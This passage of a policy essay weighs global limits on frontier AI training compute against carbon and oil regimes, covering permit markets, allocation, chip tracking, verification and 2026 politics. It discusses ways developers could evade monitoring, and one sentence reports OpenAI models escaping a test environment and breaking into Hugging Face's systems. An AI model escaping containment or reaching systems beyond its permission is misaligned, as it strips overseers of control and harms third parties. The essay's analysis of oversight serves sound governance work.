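A *stranded asset* is one that loses much of its value earlier than its owner expected, for example because a new law prevents its use. Welsby and his colleagues' results imply that about 740 billion barrels of oil reserves would be stranded in 2050. Even at a profit of $10 a barrel, that oil would be worth $7.4 trillion, though owners would have had to wait decades to sell much of it.

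Less money is at stake in AI hardware. Epoch AI assumes in its data centre records that each gigawatt of power for computing equipment costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and power connections. At that rate, the 15.7 GW at the 99 recorded sites would have cost about $600 billion. Dividing by the records' 46 per cent coverage gives a world total of roughly $1.3 trillion, including about $900 billion for servers and networks.

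Owners would lose most of the value of their computing equipment only if governments switched all of it off. A limit on frontier training would affect about a fifth of the equipment, worth some $180 billion, and owners could rent most of that to other customers. They would lose the difference between what training pays and what the next best use pays. Investors in AI developers could lose far more, because much of those companies' value depends on developing better models.

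Chips also lose value quickly without any new law. The headline claim of *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) is that the hardware is worthless in as little as three years. SpaceDaily reports that critics including the investor Michael Burry expect two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six. If the critics are right, governments that announced a limit three years in advance would strand hardly any of today's chips, whereas the same notice would do little for the owner of an oilfield with decades of production left. The notice would also give developers time to train as much as they could before the limit began, just as oil companies may pump faster when they expect restrictions.

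The losses would also fall on different people. Governments own much of the world's oil, and some depend on it to pay for public services. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. All five have other businesses. Their lenders could be exposed too, because the companies' combined capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they might still owe rent on equipment they could no longer use for training.

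If chip production halted, Nvidia would lose most of its income. Its revenue from AI computing products was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Companies that already own chips could gain, because scarcity would raise the price of renting them. In 2026, tight supply had pushed rental prices up by about 30 per cent by May, even though production was still growing.

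## Dividing a global limit into shares

How much a limit on frontier training burdens each company depends on its share of the permitted training. A developer that knows only the world budget, say 10²⁸ FLOP, doesn't know when to stop, so someone has to divide the total. Governments have tried to divide limits on carbon dioxide emissions since the 1990s, with some success inside national and regional borders and very little across them.

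### How governments have divided carbon

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed on temperature limits but did not divide the carbon budget among themselves. Each government sets its own pledge, and no rule requires the pledges to add up to the budget.

One obstacle is that different rules give very different shares. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people and, according to the Global Carbon Project, produces 32 per cent of its fossil emissions. If governments divided the 130 Gt budget for 1.5 °C equally per person, China would get 22 Gt, enough for less than two years at its present rate. Dividing it in proportion to current fossil emissions would give China 42 Gt. With 20 Gt at stake, China has good reason to keep other countries from choosing the rule.

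The United Kingdom has gone furthest in turning a national total into law. Under its Climate Change Act of 2008, the government must set a limit on greenhouse gas emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about twelve years ahead, and must keep emissions within it. The budget for 2008–2012 was the equivalent of 3,018 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the one for 2033–2037 is 965 million. The country met its first three budgets. Campaigners have twice persuaded the High Court that the government's plans for meeting later ones were inadequate, which they could not have done with a voluntary pledge.

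The European Union divides its limit among companies. Since 2005, power stations and heavy industry have needed a permit for each tonne they emit, and they can trade permits under a cap that falls every year. Governments issued too many at first, and by 2007 a permit cost almost nothing. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph estimates that covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Subsidies for wind and solar power and the recession after 2008 also contributed to that fall.

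These schemes limit the burning of fuel. Campaigners for a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty want governments to limit extraction instead, by ending new exploration and sharing out the decline in production. The unextractable shares that Welsby and his colleagues estimated would then become something like national quotas. Several Pacific island states and Colombia, a large coal exporter, support negotiations, but the biggest oil and gas producers do not.

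None of this has yet reduced global emissions. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions of 43.3 Gt in 2026, up from 42.8 Gt in 2025. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, points out that fossil emissions fell by 0.4 per cent, but a rise in emissions from land use outweighed the fall. Growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year in the previous decade to 0.3 per cent in the latest one. Regional limits can work within their borders, but the effect on the atmosphere depends on total emissions. The European Union's emissions are on course to fall by 1.5 per cent this year, while India's are on course to rise by 4.4 per cent.

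### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Christoph's proposal of February 2026 adapts the European system to AI. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and caps the total compute for such runs in each period. Developers need permits, which they can buy from one another. The number they need depends on the size of the run and on a multiplier that independent evaluators help to set:

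permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier.

Christoph gives no figures, but suppose two companies each plan a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The first has strong safeguards against misuse and gets a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs permits for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2, so it needs permits for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It can buy the extra permits or spend the money on better safeguards. Companies now do safety work largely at their own discretion, but under this system it would reduce what they spend on permits.

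The multiplier also means that the cap no longer fixes total compute. If the cap is 10²⁸ FLOP and every developer earns a multiplier of 0.5, together they may perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That would be reasonable if evaluators could tell that the risk per FLOP had halved. Climate policy does something similar when it converts methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. But physicists can measure how much heat methane traps, whereas evaluators would have to judge safeguards. A lenient evaluator would loosen the cap without anyone voting to raise it. Evaluators would also have to set the multiplier before the model existed, presumably based on the developer's security and earlier models.

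Regulators would enforce the system by auditing companies at random and raising the penalties for repeated violations. Christoph wants to make compliance cheaper than evasion rather than police every run as it happens. If the permits for a run cost $1 billion and audits catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 billion before cheating costs more on average. This approach is sensible for carbon, since one dishonest factory hardly changes the world's emissions, but it is less reassuring for frontier training, where a single developer that escapes an audit might train a catastrophic model.

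The regulator would auction permits, and Christoph would spend the revenue on auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. He also suggests that groups of countries recognise one another's audits. He names several weaknesses, including the difficulty of defining a high-stakes run, the possibility that governments would use the monitoring to spy on private companies, and the temptation for developers to split their work into pieces below the threshold.

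*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) partly addresses splitting. Its first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, including the compute for any model trained only to be distilled into another. The paper also suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of single models. A permit system would be harder to evade if the permits covered everything a developer trained.

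### Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade model

Bornstein and Bedi model a permit market mathematically. They intend it to make AI more efficient and accessible rather than to prevent a catastrophe. It covers only inference, because they think a cap on all AI development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research.

In their model, a company chooses how many FLOP to use in a year, *x*. More FLOP reduce its model's errors but cost money, so its utility is

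*u* = −*x*^(−*k*) − *ax*,

where *a* is the cost per FLOP and *k* describes how quickly errors fall. Without regulation, the company does best at

*x* = (*k* ÷ *a*)^(1 ÷ (*k* + 1)).

Under the scheme, each company gets a free allowance of *F* FLOP and can trade at a price of *b* per FLOP. If *y* is the amount it sells, or buys when *y* is negative, its utility becomes −*x*^(−*k*) − *ax* + *by*, and *x* + *y* can't exceed *F*. The best choice is now

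*x* = (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*))^(1 ÷ (*k* + 1)), with *y* = *F* − *x*.

Every FLOP now costs the company *a* in electricity and equipment plus *b* for a permit that it has to buy or could have sold. Since *b* is positive, the company always uses fewer FLOP than before. The table shows this for *k* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, in arbitrary units.

| Case | Allowance | FLOP used | FLOP sold | Utility |
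|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | none | 10 | none | −0.20 |
| Large allowance | 10 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0.34 |
| Small allowance | 2 | 3.0 | −1.0 (bought) | −0.46 |

The company cuts its use from 10 to 3 whatever its allowance. The allowance affects only the company's finances, and with these numbers the company gains from the scheme if it receives more than about 4.6. In Bornstein and Bedi's simulations, companies with large enough allowances also end up better off.

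The weak point is that they assume the price instead of deriving it from the market. Suppose every company is identical and gets an allowance of 10. At a price of 0.1, all of them want to sell 7 and none wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and each company goes back to using 10. The European carbon market failed in much the same way when governments issued too many permits. To keep the price at 0.1, the government would have to issue only about 3 per company. No company would then have anything to sell, and each would end up with a utility of −0.36, which is worse than with no scheme. The cut in computing comes from a tight cap. The payments between companies cancel out, because one company's profit on permits is another's expense.

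Their allocation rule doesn't guarantee a tight cap either. They compare two ways of handing out free permits. *Grandfathering* gives each company a fraction of its past use. *Benchmarking*, which they prefer, uses

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Here output is the number of FLOP a company uses, the benchmark is the power that regulators allow per FLOP, and the assistance factor lets regulators favour or penalise particular companies. A company that needs 20 per cent less power per FLOP than the benchmark gets enough allowances for 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times its counted FLOP. It can sell the surplus or do more computing. If it doubles its computing, its later allowances double too. The rule therefore encourages efficiency but doesn't fix the total number of FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi expect that total to fall as the benchmark falls, but if companies halve the power they use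 per FLOP and regulators halve the benchmark, the permitted number of FLOP stays the same.

Capping inference alone could increase catastrophic risk, because a company could train models on any inference chips that the cap left idle.

Another market method in their survey, a refundable deposit, suits safety better. A company would get its deposit back with interest if its model caused no safety problems during a set period. This would give developers a reason to prevent ordinary harms, but no company could post a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe.

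### Would the cheapest plan leave training to two or three firms?

Welsby and his colleagues allocated the permitted oil and gas by cost, and there were still many producers. No region could expand fast enough to supply everyone, and each region's later barrels cost more than its first. Neither limit applies to a trained model, because copies that cost almost nothing to make can serve the whole world. A planner who wanted a given capability as cheaply as possible would train one model and share it, so even two or three firms would be more than necessary.

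A market would probably support several frontier training runs, because each developer wants its own model and customers don't want to depend on one supplier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can currently carry out such runs, each once or twice a year. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI accounted for 28 per cent of the compute used by the five leading developers at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind for 26 per cent and Anthropic for 19 per cent, or almost three-quarters between them.

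Permit trading could concentrate training further than costs justify. Suppose a company would earn $100 billion if it alone had a frontier model, while two competing companies would earn $30 billion each. The leader would pay up to $70 billion for the permits its rival needs, just to stop the rival from getting them, and the rival would pay at most $30 billion.

A worse defect of the least-cost rule is that training permits would tend to go to whoever gets the most capability from each FLOP. Trading would produce the most powerful set of models that the budget allows, which is close to the opposite of what a safety limit is for. With oil, a planner can look for the cheapest pattern of production without affecting the harm, because moving a barrel from one producer to another hardly changes the warming it causes.

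Limiting training to a few developers could still have advantages. Inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, and a small group might find it easier to agree to slow down. But Bornstein and Bedi worry that a handful of companies could gain unchecked power over everyone else. Minimising cost takes neither the advantages nor this risk into account.

### Equal, historical and auctioned shares

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The table shows how three rules would divide a budget of 10²⁸ FLOP.

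| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per country | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 9.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Equal per person | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 7.9 × 10²⁷ |
| In proportion to AI compute since 2022 | 7.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

The American share is about 140 times as large under the last rule as under the first. China does fairly well under both of the other rules, so its government might have less to lose from the choice of rule than it would with carbon.

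Even the historical figures depend on what negotiators count. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, gives China about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but about 10 per cent of their computing power, because China relies more on slower chips. The same report puts the American share of new compute at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, so a later baseline would favour the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only large installations, gives the United States 75 per cent and China 15 per cent.

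American cloud companies build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent chips outside China. Negotiators would have to decide whether a Chinese developer's training run on chips rented in another country should count against China's share or the host's. Climate negotiators have faced a similar problem with emissions from goods that one country makes and another consumes.

Among companies, the owners and users of chips differ so much that allocating shares to one or the other could decide who gets to train at all. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that the five largest American owners held 71 per cent of compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI puts Google's share alone at about 25 per cent, the equivalent of 5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic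 would get almost nothing from a division by ownership. Amazon and Microsoft, whose own AI laboratories appear less advanced, would get a great deal and could sell permits to the companies that rent their chips.

Dividing the budget among the users of compute rather than its owners would produce quite different shares. If the five leading developers split it equally, each would get 20 per cent. If they split it in proportion to the compute they used at the end of 2025, OpenAI would get 28 per cent and SpaceXAI 10 per cent. The choice between these two methods changes the shares much less than the choice between owners and users. The estimates of use are too rough to settle a dispute over shares. With the other four developers at their median values, Google DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 18 to 36 per cent. Regulators would need audited records, and companies hoping for a large share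 would have a reason to declare all their chips.

Basing shares on past compute use also rewards whoever expanded fastest. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, so moving the baseline by a year could change its share considerably. If governments announced a future baseline, developers would rush to increase their compute use before it. In climate talks, by contrast, poorer countries argue that those who have already emitted the most should get less of what remains.

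An auction avoids the argument about history, but the richest developers would win most of the permits. Other countries could still benefit if they received a share of the revenue. If permits sold for $10 billion per 10²⁷ FLOP, a budget of 10²⁸ FLOP would raise $100 billion. Divided equally among the world's people, this would come to about $12 each, or about $18 billion for India. If the permits themselves were instead allocated equally per person, India could raise the same amount by selling its share to developers elsewhere.

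In theory, then, the three rules lead to the same training and differ only in who gets paid. Bornstein and Bedi's model has this property, since a company's use of FLOP doesn't depend on its allowance. But the rules are equivalent only if anyone can buy permits from anyone else. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and is very unlikely to let a Chinese developer buy American permits. Trade between rival countries would therefore probably leave the initial shares unchanged, and their governments would bargain over those shares as they do over weapons.

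Carbon markets often give factories free permits so that they don't move to places with weaker rules. Bornstein and Bedi expect AI companies to move in the same way, which they call "AI leakage". A steelmaker that moves has to build a new plant, but an AI developer can rent chips abroad and send its code over the internet. Free permits in a single country would give developers less reason to leave, but leaving would be just as easy, so a limit on training needs to cover every country with a significant number of chips.

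### Pooling permits

Trading is safe for carbon because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. Regulators have encountered pollutants for which this is not true, such as mercury, which settles partly near its source. If one power station buys everyone else's mercury permits, total emissions stay within the cap, but people downwind are exposed to far more mercury.

If the danger comes from one large training run, any permit market could allow a company to buy enough permits for such a run. For example, if governments split a budget of 10²⁸ FLOP equally among 20 companies, any of them could reach a danger line of 10²⁷ by buying one other company's share. Companies would have a strong motive to do so, because one large run produces a better model than two smaller ones. Trading would therefore tend to undo the safe initial division.

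Companies could also accumulate permits without an open market. Two companies could merge or train a model together, or one could save its permits from year to year, as Bornstein and Bedi would allow and many carbon markets already do. Saving a carbon permit does little harm because it delays a tonne of emissions. But as methods improve, a company could use a saved training permit to train a more capable model each year, so training permits should expire quickly.

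Regulators could make large runs more expensive by requiring permits in proportion to the square of a run's compute. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed one permit, a run of 10²⁷ would need 100. This rule fits if risk also rises with the square of compute, and Christoph's multiplier could include it. But a high price only discourages a dangerous run, and the developers most able to attempt one also have the most money.

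A per-run ceiling forbids companies from pooling permits for a single run that reaches the line. *Keep the Future Human* argues that limits should be hard and as unambiguous as possible, and a ceiling can be added to a permit market without changing how the market works. With a ceiling of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that bought permits for 2 × 10²⁷ could train two models of the largest permitted size, and neither would reach the line. This answers the pooling objection for single runs, provided the ceiling falls as methods improve.

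The ceiling also has to apply to the model rather than to the company holding the permits. Otherwise one company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sell the weights to another, which could add 9 × 10²⁶ of its own. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting all the compute upstream of the final system, which would prevent this.

Even with such a ceiling, one company could buy the permits for every large model that the budget allows. Governments that objected could forbid anyone to hold more than a fifth of the permits. At least five developers would then remain if the whole budget were used, but this would cost more than the cheapest plan.

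## Finding the chips and enforcing the limit

A share of a compute budget limits a developer only if others can check how much compute the developer uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) starts from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be supervised. Enforcers must then keep newly made chips inside a monitored system, find existing chips outside it, and stop forbidden training within it.

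Most proposals focus on the last task. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two of the four proposals that give a numerical ban, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *Keep the Future Human*, include no measure for finding hidden chips.

### Keeping track of new chips

New AI chips are easier to control than new oil, gas and coal, which companies extract in dozens of countries. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands could therefore stop most production by acting together.

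In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments refuse sales to anyone outside the system and halt production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today, partly because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

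Parts of such a system already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware measures by how ready they are. Export controls on chips are in use. A register of chips would need engineering work but no new science, and so would checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of this check would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

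The rapid growth in chips would help inspectors, because unrecorded chips would hold a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and governments record every new chip from today, recorded chips will make up about 60 per cent of the total after one year and 84 per cent after two, even if no old chips are scrapped.

Production may not stay so concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari collects assessments of its progress that range from "generations behind" in key areas to approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also describes a model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up the rival's own chip-making. If the United States uses the supply chain to hold China back, it may weaken the means of control that an agreement would need. This would matter less if China joined the agreement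 and let inspectors into its factories.

### Finding chips that already exist

At the start of an agreement, owners would declare the chips they already have, and inspectors would search for any they left out. Public sources don't show where many of the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that Epoch AI had identified facilities holding 15 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in its count. Epoch AI had looked only for large sites, and it estimates that its current records cover 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute.

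Owners are easier to trace than buildings. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the chips to a company. It attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary use. But if one group held a million H100-equivalents, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks, so public records alone can't rule out a large secret run.

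Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has nothing distinctive on the outside. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public study, in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

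Electricity records are less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit them. It put the number above 0.1 megawatts at between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of other businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

The next table shows how easily outsiders could find a site and how long the site would take to reach three of the proposed ceilings. It uses the speed assumed earlier for current training, 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100-equivalent at 40 per cent utilisation.

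| H100-equivalents | Power | Chance of finding the site | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | High | 5 months | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Fairly high | 4 years | 2 weeks | 35 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Low | 40 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very low | 400 years | 4 years | 5 months |

A site too small for satellites to find would need more than four years to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a site with 1,000 chips could exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ in two weeks. If efficiency triples every year, a ceiling that starts at 10²⁷ has to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so a 10-megawatt site will gain computing power without becoming easier to see.

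This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before the other two tasks. Inspectors who follow chips from the factory, or watch them in a monitored data centre, already know where the chips are. A lower ceiling means inspectors must watch more chips, which raises the cost, but their methods still work.

The chances of detection in the table assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide. People who work at such a site may be a better source of information than satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective.

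Controlling the supply of new chips would also make the search easier over time. If a hidden site cannot get new chips, its computing power falls as the old ones fail, and most of the hidden stock might be gone within a decade.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers have usually trained frontier models in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections, because the chips constantly exchange data. Researchers are now developing methods that need much less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixteenth of the lowest threshold proposed for a ban. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

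If developers can split a training run across several sites, the size of a building will be a poor guide to the size of the run. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. An agreement could not exempt every site below a certain size, because a developer might use several exempt sites to train the same model.

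For now, governments could regulate AI compute without controlling computing in general, because a frontier run still takes tens of thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Mueller disagrees, arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control of computing in general, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection would have more force under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, because developers could reach it with far fewer chips.

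### Watching the chips in monitored sites

Once chips are in a monitored data centre, inspectors need to know what their owners do with them. This table gives Ansari's ratings for some of the main measures.

| Measure | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Count chips and check records | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Show who used which chips, and for how long | Usable now |
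| Classifying jobs by power and network use | Tell AI training from other work | Usable now if owners cooperate |
| A FLOP meter on the chip | Record how much computation it does | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Show that a declared run took place as described | Needs research |
| A licence built into the chip | Disable it unless regulators renew the licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several governments | Prevent a large run until all of them agree | Speculative |

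The measures that a treaty between rivals needs most are among the least developed. For example, classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who want to hide their training. The H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by the owner.

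A purpose-built meter would take up little space on a chip. One design uses 10,000 small security circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would take up at most half of one per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Time is the harder constraint. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the meters. If work began now, the meters would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. By then, with efficiency tripling every year, a ceiling that started at 10²⁷ FLOP would have fallen to between 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²³.

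Meters would be especially useful under such a low ceiling because they work equally well at sites of any size. Ansari doesn't think they have to be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show when someone has tampered with them, and the same principle could apply to chips.

Built-in licences raise a political problem that engineers can't solve. Whoever can withhold a licence can switch off another country's data centres, and at present that would probably be the United States. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip might reassure buyers, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

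Koopmanschap and Barten still expect supervision of monitored sites to work, because a site's power can be cut if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. That would prevent forbidden training, but it would also interrupt service for everyone who uses the models running there. The finer methods would let permitted work continue, which would make owners more willing to accept inspection.

### Inspectors inside the companies

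AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", which needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine equipment, and read, but not change, messages, code and records of chip use. The article points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

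One weakness of the comparison with warheads is that inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build them, while inspectors who read a company's code learn the methods that its government most wants to keep from its rival. The article argues that foreign spies can already steal most of these secrets. Even if that is true, politicians may find it hard to defend handing the secrets over. Inspectors in known companies would also miss secret projects, so the plan still depends on counting chips.

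Whole-lab inspection is still the best answer to the claim that governments must wait for better technology. Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often replace technical measures that don't exist yet. Governments could start with intrusive inspections and relax them as more private methods of checking became reliable.

### What a running total requires

All of these measures can support a ceiling on each training run. In the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, each data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The owner then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The inspectors don't need to know how much training everyone has done in total.

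A cumulative budget does require that total, including every experiment and failed run, so small errors in many places add up.

One way to check a register is to repeat part of the training. A developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next, and see whether they get the same result. To protect secrets, they would do this on computers that both sides trust, but nobody has built such computers yet.

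Suppose a site with 800,000 H100-equivalents performs 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and its owner uses false entries to hide a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The false entries cover 5 per cent of the site's computation. If a false entry always fails the check, and inspectors check *n* equal-sized samples at random, then

chance of finding a false entry = 1 − 0.95^*n*.

With 60 samples, the chance is 95 per cent.

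Now suppose the owner labels 10²⁶ FLOP of training as inference. This doesn't break a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but the training goes uncounted in a world budget. The false entries cover only 0.5 per cent of the site's computation, so inspectors need about 600 samples for the same chance of finding one. The world's AI chips are equivalent to about 50 sites of this size. If the owner of each mislabelled 10²⁶ FLOP, 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would go uncounted, half of a 10²⁸ budget, even if no run came near the ceiling.

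Honest mistakes have the same effect. The world's AI chips can perform about 10³⁰ FLOP a year. If inspectors misclassified 5 per cent of that, the error would be 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, five times the whole budget. The disclosures that Lifland proposes would need an error rate far below 5 per cent to track how much of the budget has been used.

Carbon emissions are easier to account for than training compute in two ways. First, accountants can estimate emissions from the amount of fuel sold, without monitoring every car. Chip sales show how much computation is possible, but not how much of it is frontier training. Second, scientists can compare reported emissions with the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. This check is rough because oceans and plants absorb different amounts from year to year, but it would eventually reveal a very large error. Computation leaves no such trace, so if developers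 left half of their training out of the ledger, no similar measurement could reveal it.

### The politics of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

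Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development. On 12 September Amodei went further and called on companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

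President Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In Congress, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted to slow development, while Republican Speaker Mike Johnson wanted safeguards that would not make the country lose its lead. Neither proposed specific rules. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that even the executive who proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit with China might not be possible.

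China's government also declined to endorse a slowdown. When asked about the executives' calls, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later, he said that China gives equal weight to development and security and wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). Some of the government's advisers are blunter. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, as telling a forum on 2 December that "development is paramount".

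During President Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the US and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the White House and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Bessent said in November that it had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit AI training.

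Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of 30 November 2026 from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. When Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, it plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. These areas don't include a limit on compute, but the independent checks could give inspectors useful experience.

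### Whether governments would agree to a limit

The best reason to expect an agreement is that neither government wants to lose control of AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that China's leaders have a selfish reason to talk, because an uncontrollable American model could cause chaos in China and threaten the Communist Party's rule. Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent's stated reason for refusing also depends on what China does, so a credible Chinese offer would remove it.

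The US and Chinese governments both already restrict AI models. The Trump administration kept two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks in 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, China's flexible system of mandatory registration and testing didn't dramatically slow innovation. These measures are domestic and don't limit training compute, but they show that neither government objects in principle to controlling its AI companies.

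The case against is stronger for now. Leaders on both sides say their country must keep developing AI, and the new dialogue commits them only to exchange views. They would also have to agree on shares, and a division based on existing chips would preserve the American lead. A Chinese state television post summarised by the Center for American Progress set two conditions for talks: the United States should separate real security threats from mere competition, and it should first show that its rules bind its own companies. A limit that preserved the American lead would have trouble meeting the first condition.

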